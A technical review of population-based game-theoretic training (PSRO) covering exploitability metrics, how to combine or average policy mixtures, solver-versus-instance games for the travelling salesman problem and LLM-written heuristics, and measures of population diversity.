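A population's exploitability is that of its least exploitable mixture, so every solver's score is an upper bound on it, and the lowest score is the closest. The bound may be tight for one population and loose for another, so the populations could be ranked wrongly even if the same solver is used for all of them.

Each algorithm should be scored on its own mixture only when the aim is to compare what the algorithms would play at each point, because the mixture is then part of what they deliver. Wang and colleagues accept the usual plot for that purpose, and *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024), which combines several solvers within a run, relies on this exception in reply to their criticism. Such a comparison can show which whole algorithm plays better after 50 rounds, but not whether one set of training weights found better policies,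 because the output weights differ too.

### How the choice of score changed published comparisons

Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a random zero-sum game with 100 strategies per player, averaging over 10 starting points. When they scored each algorithm with its own solver, fictitious play led for about 30 rounds before double oracle overtook it. Using population exploitability, which they approximated with their local search, they found that the early lead came from the scoring method. Population exploitability also gave much smoother curves than Nash scoring, as expected for a quantity that cannot rise.

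In their experiments on two-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, they trained the best responses with deep reinforcement learning and simulated 1,000 matches for each entry in the payoff table. They scored the resulting mixtures against exact best responses.

With Nash scoring, double oracle beat fictitious play in both games. With uniform scoring, double oracle's exploitability in Leduc poker rose over much of the run, as though new policies were making the population worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that double oracle's later policies are good at exploiting a flaw in the current Nash mixture but otherwise poor at poker. Including these policies in the population stops the Nash mixture from having that flaw, but they should not be played often, and uniform weights play them as often as any other policy. In Kuhn poker, fictitious play's exploitability seemed stuck well above zero after 100 rounds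 under uniform scoring, but Nash scoring showed that it had already found most of the policies it needed.

The comparison of double oracle with projected replicator dynamics in Leduc poker is more worrying for earlier work, since the ranking was right and only the size of the difference was wrong:

| Solver used for scoring | Result in Leduc poker |
|---|---|
| Each algorithm's own | Projected replicator dynamics far ahead |
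| Nash for both | Almost no difference |
| Projected replicator dynamics for both | Similar at first, then a small, steady lead for projected replicator dynamics |

Wang and colleagues trust the last row most, because the mixtures from projected replicator dynamics were less exploitable than the Nash mixtures in both sets of populations. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from better output weights, not from better policies. The minimum weight in these runs, one ten-billionth, was too small to matter. The likelier reason these mixtures were less exploitable is that the solver stopped after 100,000 small steps, before its average had settled on a Nash mixture, and so left some weight on policies that a Nash mixture would exclude.

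To find out how common the problem was, they read published code and tried to reproduce published results. They found that OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games and algorithms, measured progress by the exploitability of the mixture used for training, and concluded that Lanctot and colleagues' original PSRO paper and Muller and colleagues' later one had done the same. For some results they had to infer the solver from the shape of the curve, because fictitious play's exploitability swings wildly under Nash scoring and falls smoothly under uniform scoring.

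Some more recent work avoids this flaw. Zhang and colleagues use population exploitability as their main measure for every method they compare, and separately report the exploitability of each method's own mixture.

### When the best response is learned

Exploitability depends on an exact best response, which nobody can compute in a large game, so researchers train an opponent with reinforcement learning and measure how much it wins. The trained opponent can't win more than the best response would, so the measured figure is a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling noise.

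The bound can be very loose. Against the mixture that always plays a3, a learner that never discovers a2 can at best tie, so the measured exploitability would be 0 when the true value is 2. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that a better learner gives a more accurate estimate. A paper that uses a weak learner will therefore tend to report lower exploitability for the same mixture, making the mixture look better than it is.

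A high measured value is still informative, because the opponent that produced it really does win by that much, but a low value may only mean that training the opponent failed. If one mixture measures 0.1 and another 0.2, the first could still have the higher true value.

Wang and colleagues tested a popular shortcut that avoids training new opponents. It pools all the policies from all the runs in a study and looks for the best response within the pool. Their Leduc poker pool had 1,350 policies per player, from three training rules with three runs each and 150 policies per run. Fictitious play's mixtures were the most exploitable when measured against exact best responses, but looked less exploitable than the others when measured against the pool. This can happen when one rule's policies exploit another's but not the reverse. In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues suggest that training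 against uniform mixtures made fictitious play's policies harder for the others to exploit. Pooling more runs of the same rules may not help if none of them produces the kind of policy that fictitious play is weak against.

Estimates of population exploitability can be too low if the opponent is weak, or too high if the search fails to find the least exploitable mixture. Zhang and colleagues had to estimate it for Goofspiel with 13 cards. For PSRO with uniform weights, their average estimate over four runs rose from 0.200 to 0.254 between 115 million and 134 million steps of play. The true value cannot rise as a run adds policies, so the errors in the two estimates must add up to at least 0.054. Gaps of that size between methods in the same game are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

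Researchers can compute exploitability exactly in larger games than they have tended to use. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released code that does this for five games, including versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. A player can face millions of distinct situations in these games, yet the calculation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Rudolph and colleagues argue that scores from games as small as Leduc poker are a poor guide to large ones, because small games require near-exact play in a few recurring situations, while large games require good play in situations the learner has never met. They also reject head-to-head matches as a substitute for exploitability, because these games tend to be non-transitive.

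Across 7,000 training runs with exact scores, PSRO and three other specialised methods did no better than general-purpose policy-gradient algorithms, which train a single policy rather than a population. Only each algorithm's final output was scored, so it remains unknown whether a different mixture of PSRO's policies would have done better than the one it played.

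## Deploying a mixture of learned solvers

An agent that plays a mixture in the usual sense draws one policy and keeps it for the whole match. Engineers often run all the policies at every step instead and average their outputs. The same weights can lead to very different play under the two methods, and the most direct comparison of Nash, uniform and top-2 weights used averaging.

### Drawing one policy or averaging at every step

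Suppose a player moves left or right twice. One policy always plays left-left and the other always plays right-right, and each has a weight of one half. Averaging makes left and right equally likely at both steps, so the player often starts with one policy's move and finishes with the other's:

| Moves | Draw one policy | Average at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Left, right | 0 | 1/4 |
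| Right, left | 0 | 1/4 |
| Right, right | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Half of all games now contain a mismatched pair, which neither policy would play. How much this matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose the opponent secretly picks a direction in advance, and the player wins 1 by going the other way twice and loses 1 otherwise. Drawing a policy earns 0 on average, the value of this game, whichever direction the opponent picks. Averaging earns −1/2, because mismatched pairs always lose and the remaining games break even on average.

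If mismatched pairs won instead, averaging would earn 1/2, so it isn't always worse than drawing. But the payoff table can't be used to determine which method is better, because it has no results for the averaged policy. The worst-case guarantee of a Nash mixture therefore applies only to drawing. A designer who prefers to average can play the averaged policy against every opponent in the table and look at its worst result.

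In a game with a single decision, such as rock-paper-scissors, averaging action probabilities and drawing a policy come to the same thing.

### Correcting the weights at each step

An agent can act step by step and still reproduce the draw exactly if it adjusts the weights as the game goes on. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, used this equivalence to run fictitious play in games with many steps. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, give the formula for two policies, and it extends to any number:

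probability of action a in state s = Σ w_i x_i(s) π_i(a | s) ÷ Σ w_i x_i(s)

Here w_i is the weight of policy i in the mixture, and π_i(a | s) is the probability that policy i plays a in state s. The new term, x_i(s), is the product of the probabilities that policy i gives to the agent's earlier moves. The opponent's moves and chance events also affect whether the game reaches s, but their probabilities would multiply every policy's term by the same factor, so they cancel.

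In the left-right game, both policies start with x = 1, and the agent first moves left or right with equal probability. After a move to the left, x is still 1 for the left-left policy but 0 for the other, so the agent always plays left again.

Policies that randomise need a smaller correction. Suppose two policies start with equal weights, and at each step one plays left 90% of the time and the other 10%. After a first move to the left, the adjusted weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the chance of a second left is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 under plain averaging.

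By Bayes' rule, the adjusted weight of a policy is the probability that the agent would have drawn it, given the agent's moves so far. In a long game the weights therefore tend to settle on one policy, unless the policies behave alike. The correction needs no extra network runs, because averaging already requires every policy's action probabilities at every step. The agent only needs to keep a running product for each policy.

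The formula assumes perfect recall, meaning that the agent's current information includes everything it has observed and every move it has made. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) states that, with perfect recall, every lottery over whole policies has an equivalent step-by-step policy and vice versa. In the left-right game, a player who forgets the first move has no step-by-step policy that chooses each side half the time and then matches that choice. Drawing a whole policy still works, because the player knows which policy it is using and so doesn't need to remember the move.

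*Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) notes that when fictitious play stores step-by-step strategies, its convergence proof holds only if it uses the corrected average.

The same idea makes it possible to compress a mixture into a single network by playing many whole games, drawing a policy for each one according to the weights, and training the network to predict the moves. A policy supplies examples from a state only as often as it reaches that state, so the network learns the corrected average without x being computed. Heinrich and Silver do this for an equal-weight average of an agent's past best responses. They store past moves using reservoir sampling, which gives old and new moves the same chance of being kept. In Leduc poker, the resulting network approached an equilibrium, but the method diverged when they kept only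 a window of recent moves, which amounts to dropping the older policies from the mixture.

### Averaging Q-values

Some policies output Q-values instead of probabilities. A Q-value estimates the total reward from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020) present a method called Q-Mixing in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*. It learns a separate best response to each opponent policy. Against an opponent who draws from a known mixture of those policies, the agent averages the Q-values from its responses, weighting each by the probability of the corresponding opponent policy. They prove that this average is the true value of each action if the game has only one decision.

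Over several steps this becomes an approximation, because the opponent's behaviour reveals which policy it drew. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the opponent's policy from what the agent sees, and used its predictions as the weights. They tested Q-Mixing in Gathering, where two players compete for apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. Q-Mixing with fixed weights did better than a policy trained directly against the uniform mixture of three opponents. Adding the classifier improved results across a range of mixtures, but with much higher variance, because a wrong prediction leads to poor actions.

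They attribute the gain to specialisation. Against one opponent, a policy trained only on that opponent scored 228, while the policy trained on the mixture scored 208. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±21 and ±16, so this difference could be due to chance.

The weights in Q-Mixing describe the opponent, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that averages its own policies' Q-values using its own Nash weights. That approach can fail completely in rock-paper-scissors, because taking the highest average removes the randomness that the Nash mixture needs. Suppose the rock policy learned its Q-values against scissors, the paper policy against rock and the scissors policy against paper. Each policy values its own move at 1, but with a weight of one third on each policy, every move averages 0. An agent that takes the highest Q-value and breaks ties the same way each time then plays one move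 forever, and an opponent can beat it every time.

### Switching policies within a game

Drawing one policy for the whole game can also waste what a population has learned. *Conflux-PSRO* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person fleeing a monster on a small grid. Two of the person's policies each end in capture, so drawing either one loses, but switching from one to the other at the right moment gets the person to the shelter.

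Their method trains a routing policy that chooses which member of the population to follow in each state. It uses a modified top-k rule to select the candidates:

1. Take the policies with the largest Nash weights.
2. Keep the top one.
3. Add the candidate whose actions differ most from those of the policies already kept.
4. Repeat step 3 until the set reaches a chosen size.

The router and the selected policies then train together, and the method copies the result into a single network and adds it to the population. The combined policy then has its own results in the payoff table, so the next Nash mixture reflects its weaknesses.

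Huang and colleagues suggest, as an intuitive consideration, that an ideal router should be at least as good as the Nash mixture. This is true against the fixed opponent that the router trains on, since the router could always follow whichever policy does best against that opponent. It may be false against an opponent who adapts to the router, because a best response to one mixture can be highly exploitable.

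Networks can also be merged by averaging their parameters. *Fusion-PSRO* (Lian, 2024) does this with the k policies that have the largest Nash weights. It sets each policy's share of the average with a softmax, so the share is proportional to e raised to the policy's Nash weight. Because Nash weights lie between 0 and 1, the resulting shares are more even than the Nash weights. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.69 and 0.31. Averaging parameters approximates averaging outputs only when the networks have similar parameters. Lian uses the merged network as the starting point for training the next policy rather than as the finished player.

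### A game between solvers and problem instances

The direct comparison of weights comes from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of locations. Neural networks that solve it usually train on locations spread evenly at random, and they often do badly on other layouts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Improving Generalization Ability of TSP Solvers*, tried to fix this by turning training into a zero-sum game. One player chooses a solver, which here means a network that finds routes, and the other chooses a distribution of problem instances. The payoff is the optimality gap:

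gap = (length of the solver's route − length of the shortest route) ÷ length of the shortest route

The solver's side is trained to minimize the gap and the generator's side to maximize it. To create an instance, the generator scatters locations evenly over a square, adds random noise to each coordinate and rescales them to fit the square. A small neural network sets the amount of noise and is trained to make the current solvers perform badly.

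Training follows the PSRO loop with Nash weights. In each round, a new solver trains on the Nash mixture of instance distributions, and a new generator trains against the Nash mixture of solvers. The main experiment had seven rounds of 40 epochs each. Each solver started from the previous solver's parameters, so cumulative training rose from 40 epochs for the first solver to 280 for the last.

At the end, Wang, Yang and colleagues combine the solvers by averaging at every step. They give one formula for solvers that output action probabilities and another for solvers that output Q-values:

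- π_mix(a | s) = Σ σ(π) π(a | s)
- Q_mix(s, a) = Σ σ(π) Q_π(s, a)

In both, σ(π) is the Nash weight of solver π, and the sum runs over the population. The weights stay the same at every step, without the correction that would make averaging the solvers equivalent to drawing one of them.

Every solver in the mixture has to process every step, so the running time grows with the number of solvers. The deployed mixture therefore includes only the solvers with the largest weights, as many as are needed for those weights to add up to at least 99%. This is usually one to three solvers.

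### Results against the base solver

The base solver was LIH, an existing network that starts with a complete route and improves it over a fixed number of steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained one version in the game from scratch, and also fine-tuned a version that had already trained on evenly spread locations. These are the average gaps after 1,000 improvement steps on 1,000 generated instances:

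| Locations | LIH | Game, from scratch | Game, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.72% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 1.72% | 1.68% | 1.70% |
| 100 | 8.48% | 4.43% | 4.00% |

The improvement is large for 20 and 100 locations and negligible for 50. LIH also had 280 epochs of training, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. But the test instances were evenly spread locations with random noise added, which is also how the generator makes its training instances, so they are a fairly easy test of how well the solvers handle unfamiliar layouts.

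TSPLIB, a public library of travelling-salesman problems, is a better test. The average gap there was 17.12% for LIH, 5.13% for the version trained from scratch, 5.49% for the fine-tuned version and 3.46% for OR-Tools, Google's general-purpose optimisation software. The LIH results come from its original paper, which trained it for 200 epochs, so this comparison is less even than the one on generated instances.

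Wang, Yang and colleagues list results for 13 individual instances. The version trained from scratch beats OR-Tools on 12 of them, with an average gap of about 2.8%. Its overall average gap is 5.13%, so it must have done much worse on other instances. The two versions trained in the game produce routes of exactly the same length on six of the 13, including one where both routes are 7.8% longer than the shortest. Separately trained networks would be unlikely to match so often, so the two sets of results may not be independent.

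### Nash, uniform and top-2 weights on the same solvers

Those results compare game training with ordinary training, but don't show whether the output weights matter. To find out, Wang, Yang and colleagues took the solvers trained from scratch, combined them in several ways, and tested each combination on the generated instances.

They first ranked the solvers by Nash weight and varied how many of them to include. Combining several gave a much smaller gap than using only the solver with the largest weight. They then compared three mixtures:

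- the whole population with Nash weights
- the whole population with uniform weights
- the top-2 mixture

The full Nash mixture had the smallest gap. The top-2 mixture did worse, and so did uniform weights as the number of locations grew. The results appear as graphs, without numbers for the size of the differences.

Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that uniform weights fail because they give weak solvers as much influence as strong ones. The training schedule makes this very plausible. If the population consists of the seven trained solvers, four-sevenths of the weight goes to solvers trained for 160 epochs or fewer. Larger problems probably take longer to learn, which would explain why the penalty grows with the number of locations.

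This is good evidence against including half-trained solvers, but it doesn't show that equilibrium weights are needed. Uniform weights on the last two or three solvers might have done equally well without requiring a payoff table. Seven solvers all trained for 280 epochs would also be a fairer test of uniform weighting.

They explain the top-2 result by arguing that using only two solvers reduces diversity and makes the mixture worse at unseen problems. This is harder to accept, given how concentrated they say the weights are. If one or two solvers hold 99% of the Nash weight, the top-2 mixture is almost the same as the full one. Dropping the other solvers can make much difference only when a third solver has substantial weight.

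The running times suggest that the weights were especially concentrated in this population. On generated instances with 1,000 steps, the mixture trained from scratch took hardly longer than LIH alone:

| Locations | LIH | Game, from scratch | Game, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 s | 18 s | 50 s |
| 50 | 33 s | 34 s | 64 s |
| 100 | 63 s | 67 s | 2 min |

Since time grows in proportion to the number of solvers, the fine-tuned mixtures appear to use two or three solvers and the from-scratch mixtures only one. The weighting study used the from-scratch population. If one solver held 99% of the weight in that population, the full Nash mixture and the top-2 mixture would both choose actions with almost the same probabilities as the top solver alone.

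Solvers with small weights could still have some effect under averaging. Sampling an action from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to drawing a new solver at every step, so a solver with 1% of the weight makes about 10 of 1,000 moves. An occasional unusual move might allow a route that has stopped improving to improve again. The weights in the study may also have been less concentrated than the running times imply, or the difference may have been noise. Publishing the weights and repeating the comparison with other random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations.

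### Why a mixture beat the best single solver

Wang, Yang and colleagues see the full mixture's success as a sign of the theoretical stability of Nash equilibrium. But the equilibrium argument doesn't imply that the full mixture would succeed, for two reasons.

Whether the guarantee holds depends partly on how the solvers are combined. The payoff table records each solver's gap when it solves an instance alone from start to finish, so the guarantee applies to drawing one solver per instance. Averaging the solvers produces a new solver that has no entry in the table, so the guarantee does not cover it.

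The other is that the test instances came from a fixed distribution that didn't respond to the solvers. A Nash mixture has the best worst-case result against the generators in the table, but some single solver is always a best response to a fixed distribution. Drawing a solver from the mixture therefore cannot do better on average than always using the best one in the population.

If the combined solver beat every individual solver, the gain came from averaging at each step, which lets the solvers correct one another. Alternatively, the solver with the largest Nash weight may not have been the best on the test instances, in which case choosing a different one might have helped. The top-k comparison can't distinguish these explanations, because the only individual solver it includes is the one with the largest Nash weight.

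Route lengths are also easy to measure, so a simpler method is to run each solver separately on the instance and keep the shortest route. This takes about as much computation as averaging the same solvers, and the route it keeps is always at least as short as any single solver's route on that instance. It needs weights only to decide which solvers to run. A comparison with this method would show whether averaging adds anything.

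*ASP*, a later paper by the same lead author (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), again trains solvers and instance generators against each other with Nash weights, but then keeps only the best solver. It alternates this with training on several problem sizes, so that one solver can handle all of them. With POMO, a stronger base solver, the average gap over 20, 50 and 100 locations fell from 1.09% to 0.78%, even though ordinary POMO used a separate network for each size. This shows that training against a Nash mixture of instances can be useful even when the output is a single solver. It doesn't show that one solver is better than a mixture, because the base solvers differ from those in the earlier study.

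### When a language model writes the solvers

Ke, Li and colleagues introduced Algorithm Space Response Oracles (ASRO) in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*. ASRO applies the same game to computer programs. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main experiments, writes both the solvers and the programs that generate problem instances. ASRO runs the PSRO loop for eight rounds with Nash weights, but searches for each new program instead of training a neural network.

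The search uses Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), an earlier method in which a language model repeatedly revises a set of programs. Depending on the prompt, the model's task is to write a program very different from the existing ones, combine ideas, adjust numbers or remove unnecessary code. Each program fills only one part of a fixed algorithm. In online bin packing, for example, items arrive one at a time and the goal is to use as few bins as possible. The program scores each available bin, and the algorithm puts the item in the bin with the highest score.

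Ke and colleagues describe one exchange from the bin-packing runs. A generator that received most of the Nash weight produced items that seemed easy to pack at first but later left small, useless spaces in many bins. The next solver program packed items somewhat less tightly to avoid leaving these spaces.

They compared ASRO with EoH trained on a fixed distribution of instances. Lower gaps are better:

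| Problem | Test set | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | Same distribution as EoH's training | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing | Falkenauer T | 12.11% | 7.11% |
| Bin packing | Hard28, random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Bin packing | Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Travelling salesman | TSPLIB, up to 200 locations | 0.77% | 0.21% |
| Travelling salesman | TSPLIB, over 1,000 locations | 4.20% | 3.00% |
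| Vehicle routing | CVRPLIB, family A | 20.19% | 16.85% |
| Vehicle routing | CVRPLIB, family X | 25.71% | 13.65% |

The vehicle-routing problem adds several vehicles with limited capacity. ASRO had a lower gap than EoH on every test set, and the difference was often largest on the instances least like EoH's training data. ASRO also uses more computation. When both methods had 2,200 seconds on the travelling salesman problem, ASRO still did better, but most of its advantage on the largest TSPLIB instances disappeared, with a gap of 3.99% against EoH's 4.20%.

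To find out where the gains came from, Ke and colleagues also trained EoH on a varied mixture of layouts and in self-play, where each side responds only to the other's latest program:

| Training method | TSPLIB, up to 200 | 201 to 500 | 501 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH, fixed distribution | 0.77% | 1.99% | 3.40% | 4.20% |
| EoH, varied layouts | 0.44% | 1.17% | 2.03% | 3.66% |
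| EoH, self-play | 0.30% | 1.06% | 2.22% | 3.50% |
| ASRO | 0.23% | 0.67% | 1.73% | 2.82% |

Self-play accounts for much of ASRO's improvement over plain EoH, but not all of it. The self-play version drops both the old programs and the Nash weights, so either could explain the remaining difference. The ablations don't include a version that keeps every program and weights them equally, which would isolate the effect of the Nash weights. The size of the remaining difference is also uncertain, because ASRO's gap on instances with 501 to 1,000 locations is 1.73% in the ablations and 1.43% in the main results.

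The closest thing to a test of weights is an experiment by Ke and colleagues on the training instances. ASRO always draws a minimum share of these from a simple base generator, regardless of the Nash mixture. The share is 40% for the travelling salesman problem and 30% for the other two problems. Varying it on the travelling salesman problem made little difference on easy instances. On harder ones, a very small share could make training unstable because the solvers overfitted to the learned generators, while a very large share gave those generators too little influence. Pure Nash weights on the instances were therefore not the best choice for training, at least with this search method.

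Noise may be part of the reason. ASRO estimates each entry in its payoff table from two instances for bin packing, three for the travelling salesman problem and five for vehicle routing. All solvers face the same instances from a given generator, which makes comparisons between them more reliable, but a couple of unusual instances could still shift a lot of Nash weight from one solver to another.

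ASRO's weights also have no clear role after training. The algorithm returns the whole set of solver programs, but in the appendix Ke and colleagues report results for "the final ASRO solver" without explaining how they chose it. It could be the newest program, the one with the largest Nash weight or the best on some validation set. The reported gaps are therefore not evidence for any way of weighting finished solvers.

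How to use such a set would depend on the problem. For the two routing problems, a user could run every program and keep the shortest result. Online bin packing doesn't allow this, because each item has to stay where it is first placed. There the user has to commit to one program, draw one at random or combine the programs' scores as each item arrives. To combine the scores, the user would first have to put them on a common scale.

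## Measuring the diversity of a population

Wang, Yang and colleagues blamed the weak result of their top-2 mixture on a loss of diversity. Testing such an explanation requires a measure of diversity, and the simplest measures are misleading.

Counting the policies in a population doesn't measure its diversity, because some may be copies. A population of 100 identical rock policies has only one way of playing. Comparing the networks' outputs would reveal the copies, but networks can also differ in ways that never affect a result, such as which move they make once the game is already lost. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* that a slight change to a policy can also greatly change its reward, for example in a maze.

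In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) wanted a diversity measure that ignores differences with no effect on results, as well as agents that "lose in new and surprising ways". A chess program that resigns on move 10 plays differently from one that resigns on move 12, but having both doesn't help a population.

### The gamescape

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues describe policies by their results. A policy's row in the payoff table lists its average payoff against each opponent, so the row is a point in a space with one dimension per opponent. A mixture of policies earns the weighted average of their rows, which is another point in the same space. The gamescape is the set of all such points:

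gamescape = all sums Σ p_i × (row i), where every p_i is at least 0 and the p_i sum to 1

In rock-paper-scissors the rows are (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), and the gamescape is the triangle with those corners.

Adding a copy of scissors gives every row a fourth entry equal to its third. The new fourth row is identical to the third, so the gamescape is still a triangle. Deleting the fourth coordinate of every point recovers the original triangle, and repeating the third coordinate reverses the deletion. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the same holds for any redundant policy, meaning one that gets the same result against every opponent as some mixture of the others.

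The two triangles are equivalent in this sense, but repeating a coordinate stretches the triangle and raises its area from 2.60 to 3.35. Anyone who uses the area of the full gamescape as a diversity score should remove copies first.

The gamescape's dimension is also a limited measure of diversity. If every payoff is the difference between two ratings, the gamescape is a line segment, however many policies there are. But suppose three policies form a strict ladder, in which each policy beats every policy below it and every win is worth 1. Their rows in the payoff matrix are (0, 1, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 0), the corners of a triangle. The gamescape of rock-paper-scissors is also a triangle, so dimension alone does not distinguish it from the ladder.

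### Effective diversity

Effective diversity, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does separate the two:

effective diversity = Σ_i Σ_j max(A_ij, 0) × p_i × p_j

Here A is the payoff matrix and p is a Nash mixture for it. Replacing negative payoffs with zero makes each pair count once, from the winner's side. The score is therefore the sum, over all pairs, of the winner's margin times the Nash weights of both policies.

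The formula can also be used with other weights, which shows how much depends on them:

| Population | Uniform weights | Nash weights | Top-2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of three | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| The same with a copy of scissors | 5/16 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

With uniform weights, every pair contributes 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The ladder and the cycle both have three pairs, so both score 1/3. If every win is worth 1 and no two policies tie, any K policies score (K − 1)/(2K), regardless of which policies beat which. A ladder of 100 policies therefore scores 0.495, even though 99 of them are useless to anyone who has the best one.

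With Nash weights, the top policy in the ladder gets all the weight, so no two policies both have positive weight and the score is 0. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, each move still gets a third of the weight, and the score is 1/3. Adding a copy of scissors doesn't change this score, because the two copies share the same third. Top-2 weights understate the cycle's diversity because they leave only one of its three pairs.

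Effective diversity also depends on how decisive the wins are. If every win in rock-paper-scissors were worth 0.2 instead of 1, it would fall from 0.33 to 0.07. Both versions have an equilibrium mixture that nobody can exploit, but the decisive version earns more against an opponent who always plays rock. Balduzzi and colleagues count this as an advantage because they want a population that can exploit weak opponents as well as avoid losing.

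However, the score is a crude count of playing styles. It is 0.33 for ordinary rock-paper-scissors and 0.4 for a five-move version in which each move beats two others and loses to two. With payoffs between −1 and 1, it stays below 0.5 however many styles there are.

### What Nash weights leave out

A policy with no Nash weight adds nothing to effective diversity, even if the population will need it later. In a population of rock and paper, all the Nash weight is on paper, so effective diversity is 0. But rock will be needed once the population gains scissors, and it already has a third of the weight in the mixture of rock and paper that is least exploitable in the full game. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that seems dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet.

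*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives this as its main objection to the measure. Weak policies may be good at some narrow task or serve as stepping stones to stronger ones.

They also discuss a game that adds a fourth move, X, to rock-paper-scissors. X beats each of the other three by 0.4. With only the original three moves, effective diversity is 1/3 and population exploitability is 0.4, since X beats every mixture of them by that amount. Adding X, the best possible addition to this population, reduces exploitability to 0 but also reduces effective diversity to 0, because the Nash equilibrium then puts all its weight on X.

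Effective diversity can fall even if the old policies remain just as useful. Suppose a population of rock, paper and scissors gains a policy that ties with everything. Any mixture that gives the three original policies equal weight is now a Nash mixture, however much weight it puts on the new one. Effective diversity could be anything from 0 to 1/3, depending on which Nash mixture the solver returns. The maximum-entropy choice puts a quarter on each policy and gives 3/16. A paper that reports effective diversity should therefore state how it chose the Nash mixture.

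### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues proposed a measure that includes every policy, whether or not it has Nash weight. It uses a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that favours varied ones. Physicists first used it to model particles that repel each other. For a population with payoff table M, it works like this:

1. Compute L = M Mᵀ. Each entry L_ij is the dot product of rows i and j, which is large when two policies get similar results.
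2. Give each subset of policies a weight equal to the determinant of the corresponding part of L. This is the squared volume of the box that their rows span. Two identical rows span no area, so a subset that contains both has weight 0.
3. Draw a subset with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Take the average size of the subset as the diversity score.

There is no need to draw any subsets in practice, because the average size has a formula:

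expected cardinality = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹) = Σ λ_i / (1 + λ_i)

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of L, I is the identity matrix, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

In rock-paper-scissors, the empty subset has weight 1, each single move has weight 2, each pair has weight 3, and all three together have weight 0. The weights sum to 16, so the average subset size is (3 × 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 × 2)/16 = 1.5.

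One reason to prefer expected cardinality to the rank of the table, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is that rank counts a slightly different policy as much as a completely different one. Perez Nieves and colleagues compare a policy that plays rock 99% of the time and scissors 1% with another that plays rock 98% and scissors 2%. Against rock, paper and scissors, the first policy alone has an expected cardinality of 0.66. Adding the second raises it to 0.79, while adding pure scissors instead raises it to 1.25. The rank rises from 1 to 2 in both cases.

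But the ladder has exactly the same subset weights as the cycle, so it scores 1.5 too. Without Nash weights, the problem that effective diversity solved comes back, as these populations show:

| Population (wins worth 1) | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder of three | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Plus a copy of scissors | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| Plus a policy that loses to all three | 1/3 | 3 |
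| Plus a policy that beats all three | 0 | 3 |

Adding copies of a policy raises the score, although Perez Nieves and colleagues correctly note that their measure is well defined for populations with copies. The two scissors policies never appear in the same subset, but having two makes it more likely that one of them appears. Each further copy adds less, and the score never exceeds 2, the rank of the table.

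The fourth row of the table shows a more serious problem. A policy that loses every match doubles the score, because its payoff row is at right angles to all the others. This is what Balduzzi and colleagues meant by losing in a new way. Perez Nieves and colleagues reduce the danger during training by adding the diversity score to the new policy's payoff, so that losing still counts against the policy. But in a finished population, a high expected cardinality could mean many useful styles or many different ways to lose.

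### Behavioural and response diversity

Liu and colleagues distinguish measures of behavioural diversity, which compare what policies do, from measures of response diversity, which compare the results policies get against different opponents. Effective diversity and expected cardinality use only the payoff table, so they measure response diversity. Liu and colleagues propose one new measure of each kind and use the two together.

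Their behavioural measure uses the occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), which is how often play reaches state s and takes action a there, with later steps counting for less. For a new policy π′, the score is:

behavioural diversity = D(ρ with π′ ‖ ρ with the current Nash mixture)

The opponents play their own Nash mixture in both cases. D is a divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. In a game with a single decision, the formula reduces to comparing action probabilities.

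Yao and colleagues point out that the measure compares a new policy only with the Nash mixture, not with every policy in the population. For example, if the population is rock and paper, the Nash mixture is all paper. Adding a second copy of rock gets the same score as adding scissors, because neither ever plays paper. Rock counts as new, although the population already contains it, because it has no weight in the Nash mixture.

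Their response measure is the squared distance from the new policy's row, a, to the nearest point of the gamescape:

response diversity = min over mixtures β of ‖Mᵀβ − a‖²

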